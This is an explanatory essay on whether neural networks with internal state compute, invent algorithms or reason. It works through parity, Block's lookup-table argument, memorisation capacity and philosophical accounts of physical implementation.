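# Do neural networks with internal state compute, invent algorithms or reason?

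## Internal state, lookup tables and algorithms: the basic ideas

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values. Training uses examples to tune these values until the function performs some task. Such networks hold conversations, write computer code and solve competition mathematics problems. Researchers and philosophers disagree about how they do this. Some think the networks compute, discover algorithms and reason, while others think they retrieve stored examples or blend several of them. Much of the debate concerns networks with an internal state, which retain something from earlier input that affects later output.

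Whether a neural network computes, whether it invents algorithms and whether it reasons are separate questions. A network computes if its steps carry out an abstract computation such as adding or counting. An algorithm is a finite procedure that reaches its output through intermediate values and works for inputs nobody listed in advance. A network invents an algorithm if such a procedure arises without a person supplying it. Reasoning is harder to define. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) survey a wide range of definitions. The strictest requires a reasoner to take the premises to justify the conclusion, while looser ones require only transitions that follow a general procedure.

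One of these claims can be true while another is false. An engineer can set a network's numbers by hand so that it counts, and that network computes without having invented anything. Training can also produce a counting procedure that nobody wrote, but few people would call counting reasoning. A network might learn a rule of logic from textbooks in its training data and apply it correctly to new premises, and on the looser definitions it would be reasoning without having invented anything.

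### Weights, activations and where state can sit

Weights are the adjustable numbers that a network sets during training, and they stay the same while it runs. Activations are the numbers the network produces as it processes a particular input. Each unit multiplies its inputs by the weights on its connections, adds up the results, applies a simple function to the sum and passes the output to the next layer. A running state consists of activations that the network carries from one time step to the next and that affect later outputs.

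A recurrent network has a running state by construction. It reads its input one symbol at a time and updates a fixed-size vector, the hidden state, by the same rule at every step: hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, xₜ), where xₜ is the new symbol and hₜ₋₁ is the previous hidden state. This vector has to hold everything the network retains about earlier symbols, however many it has read.

Nearly all large language models use a different design, the transformer, which has a fixed number of layers and handles text as tokens (words or pieces of words). Each token position has its own vector, called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this vector as the sum of the token's initial encoding and the outputs of all the layers so far, with each layer reading from it and adding its own output. Attention moves information between positions,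 and in text-generating models it does so only from earlier tokens to later ones. One run through all the layers, called a forward pass, produces probabilities for the next token. The system picks a token, appends it to the text and starts another pass.

The residual stream accumulates over layers, not over time, so on its own it is not a running state. The key-value cache is a better candidate. Attention compares a query from the current position with a key from each earlier one, then mixes the corresponding values. The keys and values of earlier tokens never change, so software caches them for reuse. Oren, Hassid and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers are Multi-State RNNs*, argue that this makes the transformer a recurrent network whose state is a matrix with one row per token. Their argument does not depend on caching, because recomputing every key and value would give the same numbers.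 But a conventional recurrent network overwrites its state, while a transformer adds a row and leaves the others unchanged.

How much of that growing state a model needs depends on the task. When Oren and colleagues deleted the rows that received the least attention, models of about seven billion weights predicted the text of books almost as well with an eighth of the cache, but they needed half of it to answer questions about details in scientific papers. A transformer can also have a state that does not grow. *Transformers are RNNs* (2020) replaces the usual attention formula with a linear one, so that each token adds to a single matrix of fixed size and the layer becomes an ordinary recurrent network.

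State can also be stored outside the network, in the text. A chain of thought is intermediate text that a language model writes before its answer and then reads as input. In a standard transformer, a result from the top layer can get back to the bottom layer only through text the model has written. This lets the model solve some step-by-step problems that it can't solve in a single forward pass.

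### One question about twenty bits

The parity problem is to determine whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones. One way to solve it is with a lookup table, a stored list that pairs each possible input with its output. For strings of 20 bits, the table needs 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 entries, because each bit can take two values.

Another way is a machine with two states, "even" and "odd", which starts in "even" and reads the string from left to right. It needs four rules:

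- in "even", on reading 0, stay in "even";
- in "even", on reading 1, go to "odd";
- in "odd", on reading 0, stay in "odd";
- in "odd", on reading 1, go to "even".

On the string 1011, the machine passes through the states odd, odd, even and odd. The last state is the answer, since the string contains three ones. The same rules work for strings of any length.

In a recurrent network, the hidden state can serve as the machine's state, and *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (2022) points out that a very small network is enough for this. A transformer processes all positions in parallel, so it has no vector to flip as it reads. *ALTA* (2024), which compiles small programs into transformer weights, describes two alternatives. A sequential program handles one position per layer and flips a parity bit at every 1, so 20 bits need 20 layers. The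 other program counts the 1s and then takes the remainder after dividing by two.

With a chain of thought, the transformer can use the four rules again. *Transformer Working Memory Enables Regular Language Reasoning and Natural Language Length Extrapolation* (2023) describes a scratchpad in which the running parity follows each bit, so that 1011 becomes 1 1, 0 1, 1 0, 1 1. Each new parity depends only on the previous parity and the next bit. *How Transformers Learn Regular Language Recognition* (2025) proves that, with such intermediate steps, one layer is enough for a transformer to learn parity by gradient descent, the standard training method of adjusting weights in small steps that reduce the error.

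### The scale from table to algorithm

A network that gives the right answer for every 20-bit string could be using any of several methods, which differ in how far they generalize beyond the strings it was trained on. Testing it on a 21-bit string reveals some of these differences.

At one end is the exact table. In a table the system retrieves the output and does not generate it, which is how Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, draws the line; his example is a multiplication table up to 12 × 12, which has no answer for 13 × 12. The parity table likewise has no entry for any 21-bit string, and extending it by one bit doubles it to 2,097,152 entries. (A table large enough to hold a whole conversation is the idea behind Blockhead, a thought experiment by the philosopher Ned Block.)

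A system can also interpolate between stored cases, answering a new input from the stored inputs it most resembles. Yetman imagines a translation system that files English words by their pairs of letters. "Kitty" is not in its files, but the word shares more pairs with "kitten" than with any other stored word, so the system correctly returns *chaton*. Some critics think language models do only this kind of approximate retrieval. Yetman replies that the files are themselves learned representations of features of the input, so such a system already does more than look things up.

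For parity, though, resemblance is misleading. Changing any single bit flips the answer, so the 20 closest neighbours of a 20-bit string all have the opposite answer. *The Curse of Highly Variable Functions for Local Kernel Machines*, by Bengio, Delalleau and Le Roux, analyses a method that places a bell-shaped zone of influence on stored strings and adds up the contributions. To get every string of d bits right, the method needs at least 2ᵈ⁻¹ zones, which for 20 bits is 524,288, half the size of the full table. The bound assumes zones of equal width centred on actual strings; if the centres may lie anywhere, d + 1 zones suffice. The result therefore applies to blending by nearness to stored examples, not to every kind of interpolation. A 21-bit string has no place among the stored 20-bit strings. Cutting off its last bit would make it fit, but the answer would then be wrong exactly when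 that bit is 1.

A heuristic is a rule that gives the right answer on some inputs but was not derived from the general procedure. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) uses the phrase "bag of heuristics" for a large collection of unrelated rules, each active on some inputs, that together produce correct sums in language models. An example for parity is the rule that a string which reads the same backwards has an even number of ones. This is true of all 1,024 such strings of 20 bits. At 21 bits the middle bit has no partner, so the rule fails whenever that bit is 1.

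Heuristics can generalize much further than this. Suppose a network adds up the ones correctly but has learned which sums are odd only for sums from 0 to 20. It has replaced a million-entry table with an addition and a 21-entry table. Of the 2,097,152 strings of 21 bits, it lacks a learned answer for only one, the string of 21 ones, so a test on 21-bit strings would almost never reveal the gap. At 40 bits, about 44 per cent of strings contain more than 20 ones, so the gap becomes obvious.

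Trained transformers behave much like this. Those in *ALTA* coped with somewhat longer strings but failed once a string had more ones than any in training, as did transformers trained on the intermediate steps of the sum-and-remainder program. *Exploring Length Generalization in Large Language Models* (2022) kept the length fixed and varied only the number of ones, and transformers still had trouble with unfamiliar counts. It also found that networks with identical architecture, training data and error on familiar strings could differ greatly on longer ones, so a good score on the training lengths is weak evidence of where a network falls on the scale. In *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026), transformers trained to judge which of two letters is in the majority kept their accuracy above 96 per cent on longer strings, but transformers still failed on a parity task.

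That reflects what training tends to find. *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention* (2022) gives hand-chosen weights for a two-layer transformer that uses nine numbers per position and recognises parity for inputs of any length.

The general algorithm is at the far end of the scale. The two-state machine processes a 21st bit as one more step. Recurrent networks can learn such an algorithm through training, as van Rossem and Saxe (2025) observed in *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*. They trained a recurrent network with 100 units on every bit string up to length 10. After each round of training, they recorded the hidden state that followed each string, treated identical vectors as one state, and drew the transitions between states. At first the diagram grew into a complete tree with a separate state for every string, which amounts to a lookup table. When the error on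 the training strings reached zero, states began to merge, until every transition led to a state already in the diagram. At that moment the error fell for all lengths together, and it stayed at zero on strings of up to 10,000 bits.

The explanation that van Rossem and Saxe offer turns on continuity. If two hidden states lie close together and call for the same outputs, moving one towards the other also moves its output towards the correct one, so merging them is sometimes the quickest way to reduce the error. In their simplified model two states merge only if they require the same output after every possible continuation, and if

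C < N · Gⁿ⁻ᵐ

where N is the number of continuations in the training data, G (less than 1) is the factor by which one step of the untrained network shrinks distances, m is the length of the shorter of the two strings, n is the length of the shortest continuation, and C is an unknown constant that depends on the architecture. Merging therefore needs plenty of data and small initial weights, and it starts with the longer strings. The experiments fit this quite well. All 103,460 pairs of states that merged did agree on every future output, and with too little data or larger initial weights the network still fitted its training strings but did no better than chance at length 100. The finished network had many more than two states, because not every redundant pair had merged; a standard procedure for removing duplicates reduced them to the two-state machine. The model leaves out much of what happens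 in training, such as noise and interactions between distant states, and it does not carry over neatly to transformers.

### Three senses of inventing an algorithm

Nobody gave the network in this experiment the four rules, but by the end of training its weights contained an equivalent of them. In one sense, a network "invents an algorithm" when training puts a procedure into its weights. The procedure here was new to the network, though it appears in any textbook on automata. If anything deserves credit for finding it, gradient descent does, since the network itself did not search for anything.

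People also speak of invention when a running state carries out a learned procedure. While the trained network reads 10,000 bits, its weights stay fixed and only its activations change, switching between groups of equivalent states. The word "invent" fits poorly for parity, because training fixed the whole procedure before the string arrived. It fits better when the learned procedure is itself a way of learning, so that the running state comes to hold a solution to a task the weights were never trained on.

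In the third, everyday sense, a model writes down a new algorithm as a program or description that people can read, check and run without the network. The algorithm must be new to the world, so we can establish its novelty only by comparing it with what people had already published. Success in this sense does not imply success in the others, or vice versa. A language model could print a correct parity program and still get the parity of a long string wrong in a single forward pass. The recurrent network of van Rossem and Saxe handles 10,000 bits without error, but it cannot write an algorithm down because its only outputs are 0 and 1.

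## The lookup-table argument and the limits of storage

A lookup table can in principle reproduce any behaviour that has finitely many possible inputs, including conversation. This challenges the idea that behaviour alone can show that a machine thinks. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) proposed what is now called the Turing test, in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a computer and tries to work out which is the computer. In 1956 Claude Shannon and John McCarthy objected that a machine could pass by looking up each response in a "dictionary". Their dictionary pairs each response with the whole conversation so far, not just the latest message, so the machine can refer back to earlier remarks. They thought that passing the test this way would not match what people ordinarily mean by thinking.

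Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), turned the objection into a full argument, and philosophers later called his machine Blockhead. He was attacking the view that intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever anyone says. His premises are roughly these:

1. There are only finitely many strings of sentences that a person could type in an hour.
2. A large enough team could in principle list every string in which one party's replies are all sensible.
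3. A machine that searches this list can reply sensibly to anything. If the interrogator types A, it picks at random a string that begins with A and types the second sentence, B. If the interrogator then types C, it looks for strings that begin with A, B, C, and so on.
4. Such a machine has no intelligence of its own. Block gives it "the intelligence of a toaster" and credits its clever remarks to the programmers.

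Being able to reply sensibly is therefore not enough for intelligence, and whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the process that produces it.

Block allows this process to differ from ours. He argues that Martians with a very different psychology could be intelligent, and so could a machine that people had equipped with general methods of learning and problem solving. He rules out only processing as elementary as searching the table. He thinks the same table would be just as unintelligent if it had come about by a cosmic accident instead of being written by people. The argument therefore still applies if training, rather than a team of programmers, fills the table.

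The argument depends mostly on the fourth premise, which rests on intuition. Block admits he can't say what "richness" of processing is required for intelligence. He thinks a clear counterexample is enough, just as one could reject a definition of life that counted paper clips as alive, even without a better definition. Hanoch Ben-Yami, in *Behaviorism and psychologism* (2005), agrees that the machine is unintelligent but argues that its linguistic behaviour, not its inner workings, makes it unintelligent.

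### How the table grows

With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, a table that covers every possible 100-word conversation needs (10⁴)¹⁰⁰ = 10⁴⁰⁰ entries, while the observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Block considers an hour's conversation of 100 sentences, each chosen from 10¹⁵ meaningful ones, which gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible strings.

The table can be smaller than this, because most of the 10⁴⁰⁰ sequences are gibberish and the machine needs only one good reply to each remark. Block describes a version that stores the conversations as a tree with a single reply at each of the machine's turns. If the interrogator types 50 of the 100 words, only those 50 create branches, which leaves 10²⁰⁰ sequences. But each further word from the interrogator still multiplies the total by 10,000.

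Computational complexity theory studies how the resources needed for a problem grow with its size. Its main distinction is between polynomial growth, such as n², which is usually manageable, and exponential growth, such as 2ⁿ, which soon becomes unmanageable. Doubling the length n of a conversation multiplies n² by four but squares 2ⁿ, so 10⁴⁰⁰ becomes 10⁸⁰⁰. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (Aaronson, 2011) applies this distinction to the Turing test. Aaronson assumes, generously, that two people would never exchange more than 10²⁰ bits before one judged the other conscious. The table for such exchanges is finite, so a computer can in principle produce the right responses. Anyone who thinks that no computer could pass the test therefore has to argue that every program that passes would need exponentially growing resources. Nobody has proved this, and Aaronson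 sees little prospect of a proof.

Aaronson's own target is the physicist Roger Penrose, who argued from Gödel's incompleteness theorem that no computer can do what human mathematicians do. But he also describes how others have used the distinction against John Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment about a program that passes the test without understanding anything. These critics say that such examples lead us to picture something like a giant table, which could never fit in the universe. If a compact, efficient program passed the test, they argue, we could explain its success only by supposing that it had representations of abstract concepts and could learn and reason. Aaronson finds this reply very interesting but doesn't endorse it, because it would make having a mind depend on the difference between polynomial and exponential growth.

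The reply does not refute Block. He had considered the objection from size and answered that his machine only has to be logically possible, because he was criticizing a claim about the concept of intelligence. A finite table is still logically possible. The philosopher Daniel Dennett had also pressed him to amend the definition, so that a system is intelligent if it responds sensibly without an exponential explosion of search. Block seems right to reply that anyone who accepts this amendment has accepted his conclusion, because a limit on resources is a condition on the internal process.

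The complexity reply does remove any reason to suspect that a machine we actually meet is a Blockhead. Jack Copeland makes a similar point in his 2004 introduction to Turing's paper. A lookup table could pass Turing's test without thinking in some possible world, but Turing offered a criterion for the actual world and never claimed to define thinking.

Ruling out a lookup table doesn't tell us what an efficient machine contains. Block imagines a computer that simulates a person by calculating the path of every particle in their body. Because it solves the same equations repeatedly, the resources it needs need not grow exponentially with the length of the conversation. Block suspects that it would only calculate trajectories, without thinking. He concedes that he has not fully argued for this, and it will not persuade readers who believe that a good enough simulation of a thinker would think.

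### Partial tables and blurred memories

A transformer's resources grow polynomially with the length of the conversation. Its weights stay the same, its key-value cache gains one row per token, and the number of attention comparisons grows with the square of the length. A full table would not fit in the weights anyway. A trillion weights stored at 16 bits each hold 1.6 × 10¹³ bits. A table that gave the next word after every sequence of four words, from a vocabulary of 10,000, would need 10¹⁶ entries, or 625 entries for every bit available.

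These figures don't rule out a partial table. Most word sequences never occur, so a system might store only common ones and handle the rest by blending stored ones or using simple tricks. Block suggested combining a relatively small set of stored conversations with the methods of ELIZA, Joseph Weizenbaum's program that imitated a psychiatrist by spotting keywords such as "father" and returning a prepared response. He thought this hybrid might do as well in the test as most people, who get bored and misread sentences. He also noted that such tricks only postpone the combinatorial explosion. Postponing it may be enough for a test of limited length.

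The writer Ted Chiang gave a modern version of this idea in 2023, when he compared ChatGPT to a "blurry JPEG" of all the text on the Web. A JPEG file saves space by discarding fine detail, so the picture is an approximation. On this view, a language model is far too small to store its training text, so training keeps the gist and drops the exact words. When someone asks a question, the model reconstructs a plausible answer from what remains. This simple account explains why models paraphrase more than they quote, and why they state falsehoods fluently where the detail is gone. It also implies that models need not reason to write new sentences.

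The link between language models and compression is more than a metaphor. If a model gives the next word a probability p, an encoder that uses the model's predictions can record that word in about log₂(1/p) bits. A word with probability 1/2 costs one bit, and a word with probability 1/1,024 costs ten. The total for a text is, up to a choice of units, the error that training reduces, so a model that predicts text better also compresses it better. (This total leaves out the weights, so it does not by itself reward a network for having a short description.)

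But compression can also work by finding a rule. For example, the four rules of the two-state machine replace the whole parity table without losing any answers. Chiang's view therefore holds only if language models compress mainly by blurring, and the comparison with a JPEG is not evidence that they do.

Yetman examines the claim that language models are learned lookup tables. In the claim's favour, a table can reproduce any finite function, whatever process originally computed it. Networks can also store a lot, and he cites work in which image-recognition networks memorized massive sets of random data. With a large and varied enough table, a model might write articulate text and do well on some cognitive tests. Some critics seem to have such a table in mind, such as the linguist Emily Bender and her colleagues, who wrote in 2021 that a language model haphazardly stitches together sequences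 from its training data. Yetman notes that this may only describe the task, since any language model chooses words according to how they combine in text. Their description competes with other explanations only if it means that the model draws its output from a stored table.

Yetman argues against the lookup-table account by citing cases where the stored pairs could not have contained the answer. In one study, researchers trained a transformer on transcripts of the board game Othello after removing a quarter of the game tree. When they tested it on games from the whole tree, 99.98 per cent of its moves were legal. In another, a pretrained model read 60 examples that paired colour names with numerical colour codes from one part of the spectrum, then had to name colours from a different part. The right name was among its three most probable answers 34 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per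 cent when the researchers paired codes and names at random. To rule out remembered pairs, they also shifted all the codes while preserving the relations between colours, and the model scored 36 per cent.

These results are strong evidence against a bare list of inputs and outputs, but weaker evidence against heuristics, because legal Othello moves could come from many local rules about patterns on the board. The colour scores are also modest, though the marking was strict and counted "wine" as wrong if the expected answer was "dark red". Yetman accepts that behaviour cannot settle the question. He imagines a driver who reaches her children's school by an unfamiliar route. She may have a map, but she may also have tried every road or just kept turning right. He therefore looks for evidence inside the network. He also grants that language models sometimes retrieve stored text, especially when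 the model is large or the text appears often in the training data.

Yetman answers Chiang that compression may be how a model forms its representations, so compression doesn't rule them out. This is fair, but it doesn't show that the model has a general procedure. For Yetman, an internal state represents a feature of the input if it carries information about that feature and the system uses that information to behave reliably. A system that sorts inputs by their resemblance to stored examples can meet that standard without having a general procedure, as the one in his translation example does. He therefore gives good reasons to reject the bare lookup table, but a model could still be a blurred memory made of learned representations.

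### How much a network can store

Researchers have measured how much information a network can store in its parameters, which are its weights and other trained numbers. It is hard to separate what a model has stored about particular examples from what it has learned about language in general. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues avoided this problem in *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) by training transformers on random data. Random data contains no patterns, so a model can predict it better than chance only if it has stored some of it. If a random string takes 700 bits to write down, but only 100 with the help of the model's predictions, the model has stored 600 bits about it. As the dataset grew, the stored total rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. The models had between 500,000 and 1.5 billion parameters.

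Other experiments give lower figures. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) followed the same approach with random labels and much smaller transformers, and found about 0.78 bits per parameter. The maximum again grew roughly in proportion to the number of parameters. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) reports earlier work in which transformers stored about 2 bits per parameter after seeing each fact 1,000 times, but only 1 bit after 100 times. The 3.6 figure therefore depends on the kind of data, the architecture and the training.

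The estimate still gives a useful sense of scale. Suppose developers train a model with 10 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it can store 36 billion bits, or 4.5 gigabytes. If general regularities of language reduce the space needed to store a token exactly to about 3 bits, the model has room for 12 billion tokens, or 0.12 per cent of its training text. It therefore cannot store the whole text verbatim. But 12 billion tokens would fill roughly 90,000 books, and the lower estimate of 0.78 bits per parameter still leaves room for about 20,000, which is plenty for stock phrases, worked examples and well-known passages. These figures are upper limits, because the same parameters must also hold whatever the model has learned in general. When Morris and colleagues trained models on ordinary text, the models stored details of particular examples until they were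 full. With still larger datasets, they stored less of this detail and began to generalize.

The same number of bits could hold entries in a list, blurred averages or part of an algorithm, so we can't determine the form of the stored information from its size. The recurrent network of van Rossem and Saxe had room for a full table of its training strings but still learned the general parity rule. A network too small to store its data has to compress it, which it may do by blurring its examples or by finding a rule.

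## When a physical system counts as computing

Computer scientists describe a computation abstractly, as a set of states with rules for moving between them. The states of a laptop, a brain or a rock are physical, such as voltages, chemical concentrations or temperatures. Implementation is the relation between a physical system and the abstract computation it carries out. An account of implementation should explain why a calculator computes and a rock apparently doesn't, and what it means for a trained network to carry out an algorithm.

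The philosopher Hilary Putnam proposed an early account of physical computation in the 1960s, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* calls the "simple mapping account". On this account, a system implements a computation if we can pair its physical states with the computation's states so that the transitions match. If the computation goes from A to B, any physical state that corresponds to A must lead to one that corresponds to B. Many physical states may correspond to the same computational state, as when every voltage close to 5 volts counts as a 1.

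### Putnam's rock

In 1988 Putnam argued that every ordinary open system (one that its surroundings can affect) implements every finite automaton. A finite automaton is a machine with finitely many states and fixed rules for moving between them, such as the two-state parity machine. Putnam's main proof covers automata without input. The philosopher David Chalmers sets out the proof in detail and then criticizes it in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996).

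Suppose a machine cycles through three states, from A to B to C and back to A, and a rock lies in the sun from 12:00 to 12:06.

1. The rock is never in exactly the same total physical state twice, because radiation from outside keeps changing it.
2. Let s₁ be the set of all total states the rock passes through in the first minute, s₂ the set for the second minute, and so on up to s₆. By step 1, these sets do not overlap.
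3. Define a as "s₁ or s₄", b as "s₂ or s₅" and c as "s₃ or s₆".
4. Pair a with A, b with B and c with C. The rock passes through a, b, c, a, b, c, just as the machine passes through A, B, C, A, B, C.

The recipe works for any other machine. If a machine goes from A to B to C and then stays in C, we pair s₁ with A, s₂ with B and the other four sets with C. The rock then implements both machines during the same six minutes.

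John Searle reached a similar conclusion with a less detailed argument. Rescorla's *A Theory of Computational Implementation* reports that Searle claimed the wall behind him was running WordStar, an early word processor, because some pattern of molecular movements in the wall has the same structure as the program. For Searle, whether a system computes depends on how an observer interprets it.

These arguments threaten the popular view, defended by Chalmers, that the right kind of computation is sufficient for having a mind. If every rock implements every automaton, this view implies that every rock has a mind. Oron Shagrir points out in *Computation, implementation, cognition* that it also implies your brain should have all possible minds at once. Putnam concluded that computation cannot be the foundation for a theory of mind.

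More ordinary explanations would also fail. If a laptop implemented every sorting method at once, we couldn't explain why it takes time proportional to n² to sort n numbers by saying that it uses a slow method. Similarly, if a network implemented both the parity algorithm and a lookup table, we couldn't explain its success on long bit strings by saying that it uses the algorithm instead of the table.

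### What would have happened otherwise

Chalmers replies that a system doesn't count as computing just because its actual history matches the computation. The rule "A leads to B" describes what the system would do whenever it was in A. The rock fails this test because its transitions depend on its surroundings. If a cloud had passed over at 12:01, the rock might have entered a state that Putnam's mapping doesn't cover.

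An automaton can also have states that it doesn't visit on a particular run. Suppose A leads to B, B leads to A, and C leads to A. A run that starts in A never reaches C, and the recipe therefore pairs no state of the rock with C. So nothing about the rock makes it true that C would lead to A.

Chalmers then shows that Putnam's argument needs only a small repair. Suppose a system contains a clock, which reliably runs through a series of states, and a dial, which stays wherever someone sets it. We pair the successive clock states with A, B, A, B and so on when the dial is at 1, and with C, A, B, A and so on when it is at 2. All the automaton's rules now hold, even on runs that never take place. Most physical systems probably contain both parts, since marks on a rock can serve as a dial. Chalmers concludes that automata without input are too simple to describe a mind, because each of their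 states has only one successor and even a wind-up toy can have all the structure they require.

Input makes implementation harder, because one state can lead to different successors depending on the input. Putnam conceded that a rock cannot implement an automaton whose inputs and outputs it lacks, but argued that any system with the right inputs and outputs implements every automaton with that behaviour. This would still be a problem for computational theories of mind, because it would mean that only outward behaviour matters, the view that Block attacked with his lookup table. Chalmers again objects that one run doesn't settle what would have happened with other inputs, and again repairs the argument, showing that it works for any system that has a dial and records all its inputs.

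To see why, suppose a system always reports correctly whether a string has an odd or even number of ones, but enters a new state for every string it reads. We can label each state "odd" or "even" to match its string. Reading another 1 always takes the system to a state with the opposite label, and reading a 0 always takes it to a state with the same label. By this definition the system implements the two-state parity machine, although it has a separate state for every string.

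Just before its states began to merge, the recurrent network of van Rossem and Saxe was much like a lookup table. The definition therefore distinguishes a lookup table from the parity algorithm only where the table runs out of transitions. Chalmers is troubled that giant lookup tables may qualify.

His solution is to use automata whose states have parts. The state of a combinatorial state automaton is a list of values, [S¹, S², …, Sⁿ], one for each part. The automaton's rules determine each part's next value from the input and the current values of all the parts. In a physical implementation, each part must correspond to a separate region of the system, and the rules must hold for every combination of values.

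This makes the record-keeping trick unworkable in practice. A part that keeps only its own record has no information about the others, so its next value will be wrong for some combinations. Every part therefore has to copy the records of all the parts. With three parts, the records triple in length at every step and are about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times as long after 100 steps, so the system would soon outgrow the known universe.

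Rocks and walls are then no longer counterexamples, but Chalmers admits two weaknesses in his definition. The exploding system would still satisfy it, if such a system could exist. He suggests requiring a uniform causal mechanism behind each transition, but leaves the details open. The requirement for separate regions may also be too strict, because some ordinary computers move a value around in memory as space becomes free.

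Neural networks raise a similar difficulty. The parity network's state was a pattern across all 100 units, which is not a problem because the parity machine has only one variable. But a network that spread two variables over the same 100 units would fail Chalmers's test, even if it handled both perfectly. Chalmers allows that a weaker condition might be enough. Without any such condition, though, a combinatorial automaton is no harder to implement than an ordinary one, and the record-keeping trick works again.

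In 2024, Anderson and Piccinini proposed a different restriction, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a "robust mapping account". A physical state must carry exactly as much information about the course of the computation as the abstract state does. The rock fails because its physical state also shows how far through the sequence it is. A system that records every input seems to fail for the same reason, so this condition can separate the table from the algorithm. Read strictly, it may also exclude the finished parity network, which kept some redundant states, because which of these the network is in could reveal something about the string it has read.

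### Representations, functions and labels

Even a system that passes Chalmers's test may implement more than one computation. Shagrir describes a device with two inputs. If both inputs are above 5 volts, its output is above 5 volts. If both are below 2.5 volts, its output is below 2.5 volts. Otherwise, its output is between 2.5 and 5 volts. If we count only voltages above 5 as a 1, the output is 1 only when both inputs are 1, so the device computes AND. If we count everything above 2.5 as a 1, the output is 1 when at least one input is 1, so the same device computes OR.

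Both descriptions use the same physical quantity throughout, and both would still be correct for inputs that never occur. Shagrir argues that engineers could combine such devices into a system that implements two equally complex automata, each of which might be enough for a mind. Chalmers accepts that one piece of matter can have two minds, as might happen if a powerful computer ran two AI programs. Shagrir thinks this makes the computational thesis less plausible, because the extra mind would be deluded and would have no influence on what the system does.

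One way to choose between AND and OR is to ask what the voltages represent. Shagrir and some other philosophers hold that computing is a way of processing representations. This excludes rocks only if representations are fairly rare. If every state that carries information is a representation, then everything still computes. If observers may assign meanings as they like, then whether something computes depends on the observer, as Searle argued. The mathematical theory of computation also doesn't seem to require that symbols mean anything.

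Rescorla argues that computing doesn't always require representation. In his view, a system implements a model if the model accurately describes it, meaning that the system reliably follows the model's instructions. Only some instructions concern representations. For example, the model for a simple lift might have states such as "door open, first floor". Rescorla imagines a box with the right buttons and a working door, but with a red light that turns on and off when a lift would change floors. The box has the same causal pattern as a lift, but it doesn't implement the model because it can't move between floors. A real lift implements the model and doesn't need to represent anything to do so.

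Euclid's algorithm, which finds the largest common divisor of two numbers by repeatedly taking remainders, is different because its instructions are about numbers. Rescorla imagines two physically identical machines, one in a society that counts in base 10 and the other in a society that counts in base 13. Given "115" and "20", both produce "15". This is the correct remainder in base 10, but in base 13 the numerals stand for 187, 26 and 18, and dividing 187 by 26 leaves a remainder of 5. So only the machine in the first society carries out Euclid's algorithm.

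Searle's wall implements neither of these models, because it has no floors to travel between and represents no numbers. But the states of a bare automaton such as Putnam's are defined only by their role in its rules. Rescorla concedes that for such models he has to adopt restrictions like Chalmers's.

Gualtiero Piccinini (2007), in *Computing Mechanisms*, took a different approach, now called the mechanistic account. Under this account, a computing system is a mechanism whose parts have functions, as the organs of a body do. The system's own function must include processing something by rules that don't depend on the material, so that electronic or mechanical parts could do the same job. Rocks don't count as computing systems because their parts have no functions.

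Piccinini's mechanistic account also allows for mistakes. If a calculator malfunctions and prints 5 for 2 + 2, he can say that it has miscomputed the sum. On a purely causal account, it has correctly computed some other function. The distinction is harder to make for trained networks. Suppose a network has learned to tell whether a sum of ones is odd, but only for sums up to 20, and it fails on 21 ones. It may have miscomputed parity, or it may have correctly computed the narrower function that its training examples rewarded. On the mechanistic account, we can't tell which until we know what the network is supposed to compute.

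A more recent reply to Putnam makes implementation relative to a labelling scheme, which groups physical states and labels each group, instead of trying to exclude the rock. The philosopher Gottlob Frege observed that a pile of playing cards has one number if we count cards and another if we count packs. Once we have decided what to count, the answer is a matter of fact, so counting isn't trivial. Similarly, Shagrir's device computes AND under one scheme and OR under another, but under either scheme we could discover that a particular device is broken.

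Some schemes are also better than others. Engineers choose groups of voltages that their circuits can reliably tell apart, and scientists prefer schemes that predict what a system will do in new situations. Putnam's scheme does badly by these standards because, as Jack Copeland objected in 1996, it starts from a given computation and then divides up the rock's history to fit.

Labelling schemes give a sensible account of scientific practice and preserve explanations like the one about sorting. They are less helpful to the computational theory of mind, because whether a rock has a mind should not depend on which labels someone finds useful.

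### The chip and the trained network

Philosophers have not settled on one account, and Shagrir notes in *The Nature of Physical Computation* that some even speak of a foundational crisis. But the chips that run neural networks compute on any of the accounts above, because engineers design them to carry out logical and arithmetical operations, their circuits respond reliably to different inputs, and their states represent numbers.

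Whether neural networks as such compute is a broader question. Piccinini (2008), in *Some neural networks compute, others don't*, defends four claims about it, using "compute" in the sense of computer science:

- Many neural networks compute.
- Some compute in the classical way, including ordinary digital computers, which are very large networks of logic gates.
- Others compute in a non-classical way.
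- Still others do not compute at all, and brains may well be among them.

Many philosophers believe that computing requires executing a program, which seems to rule out neural networks. Martin Roth argued in 2005 that such networks do execute programs. An earlier paper by Piccinini, *Connectionist Computation* (2007), instead rejects the requirement. The parity example supports this view, because the hidden states of van Rossem and Saxe's recurrent network followed the four rules even though the network, like an AND gate, had no stored instructions to read.

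Language models are probably not among Piccinini's doubtful cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines digital computers as systems that manipulate strings of discrete states in ways that depend on each state's position. Language models work on strings of tokens, and the chips they run on store each activation in a finite number of bits.

A language model can compute without having learned any interesting algorithm. A chip that looks up answers in a parity table also computes. When a chip runs a neural network, it executes the same program whatever the weights are.

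One system can fit several computational descriptions at once. Rescorla's lift, for instance, may implement both the model with doors and floors and the circuit of logic gates that controls the lift. For a trained network, we can describe the gates on the chip, the weighted sums in the network, or the procedure that training has put into the weights. We already know what the gates and sums are because people designed them. When researchers disagree about whether a network uses a table, a set of heuristics or an algorithm, they disagree about the learned procedure, which nobody wrote.

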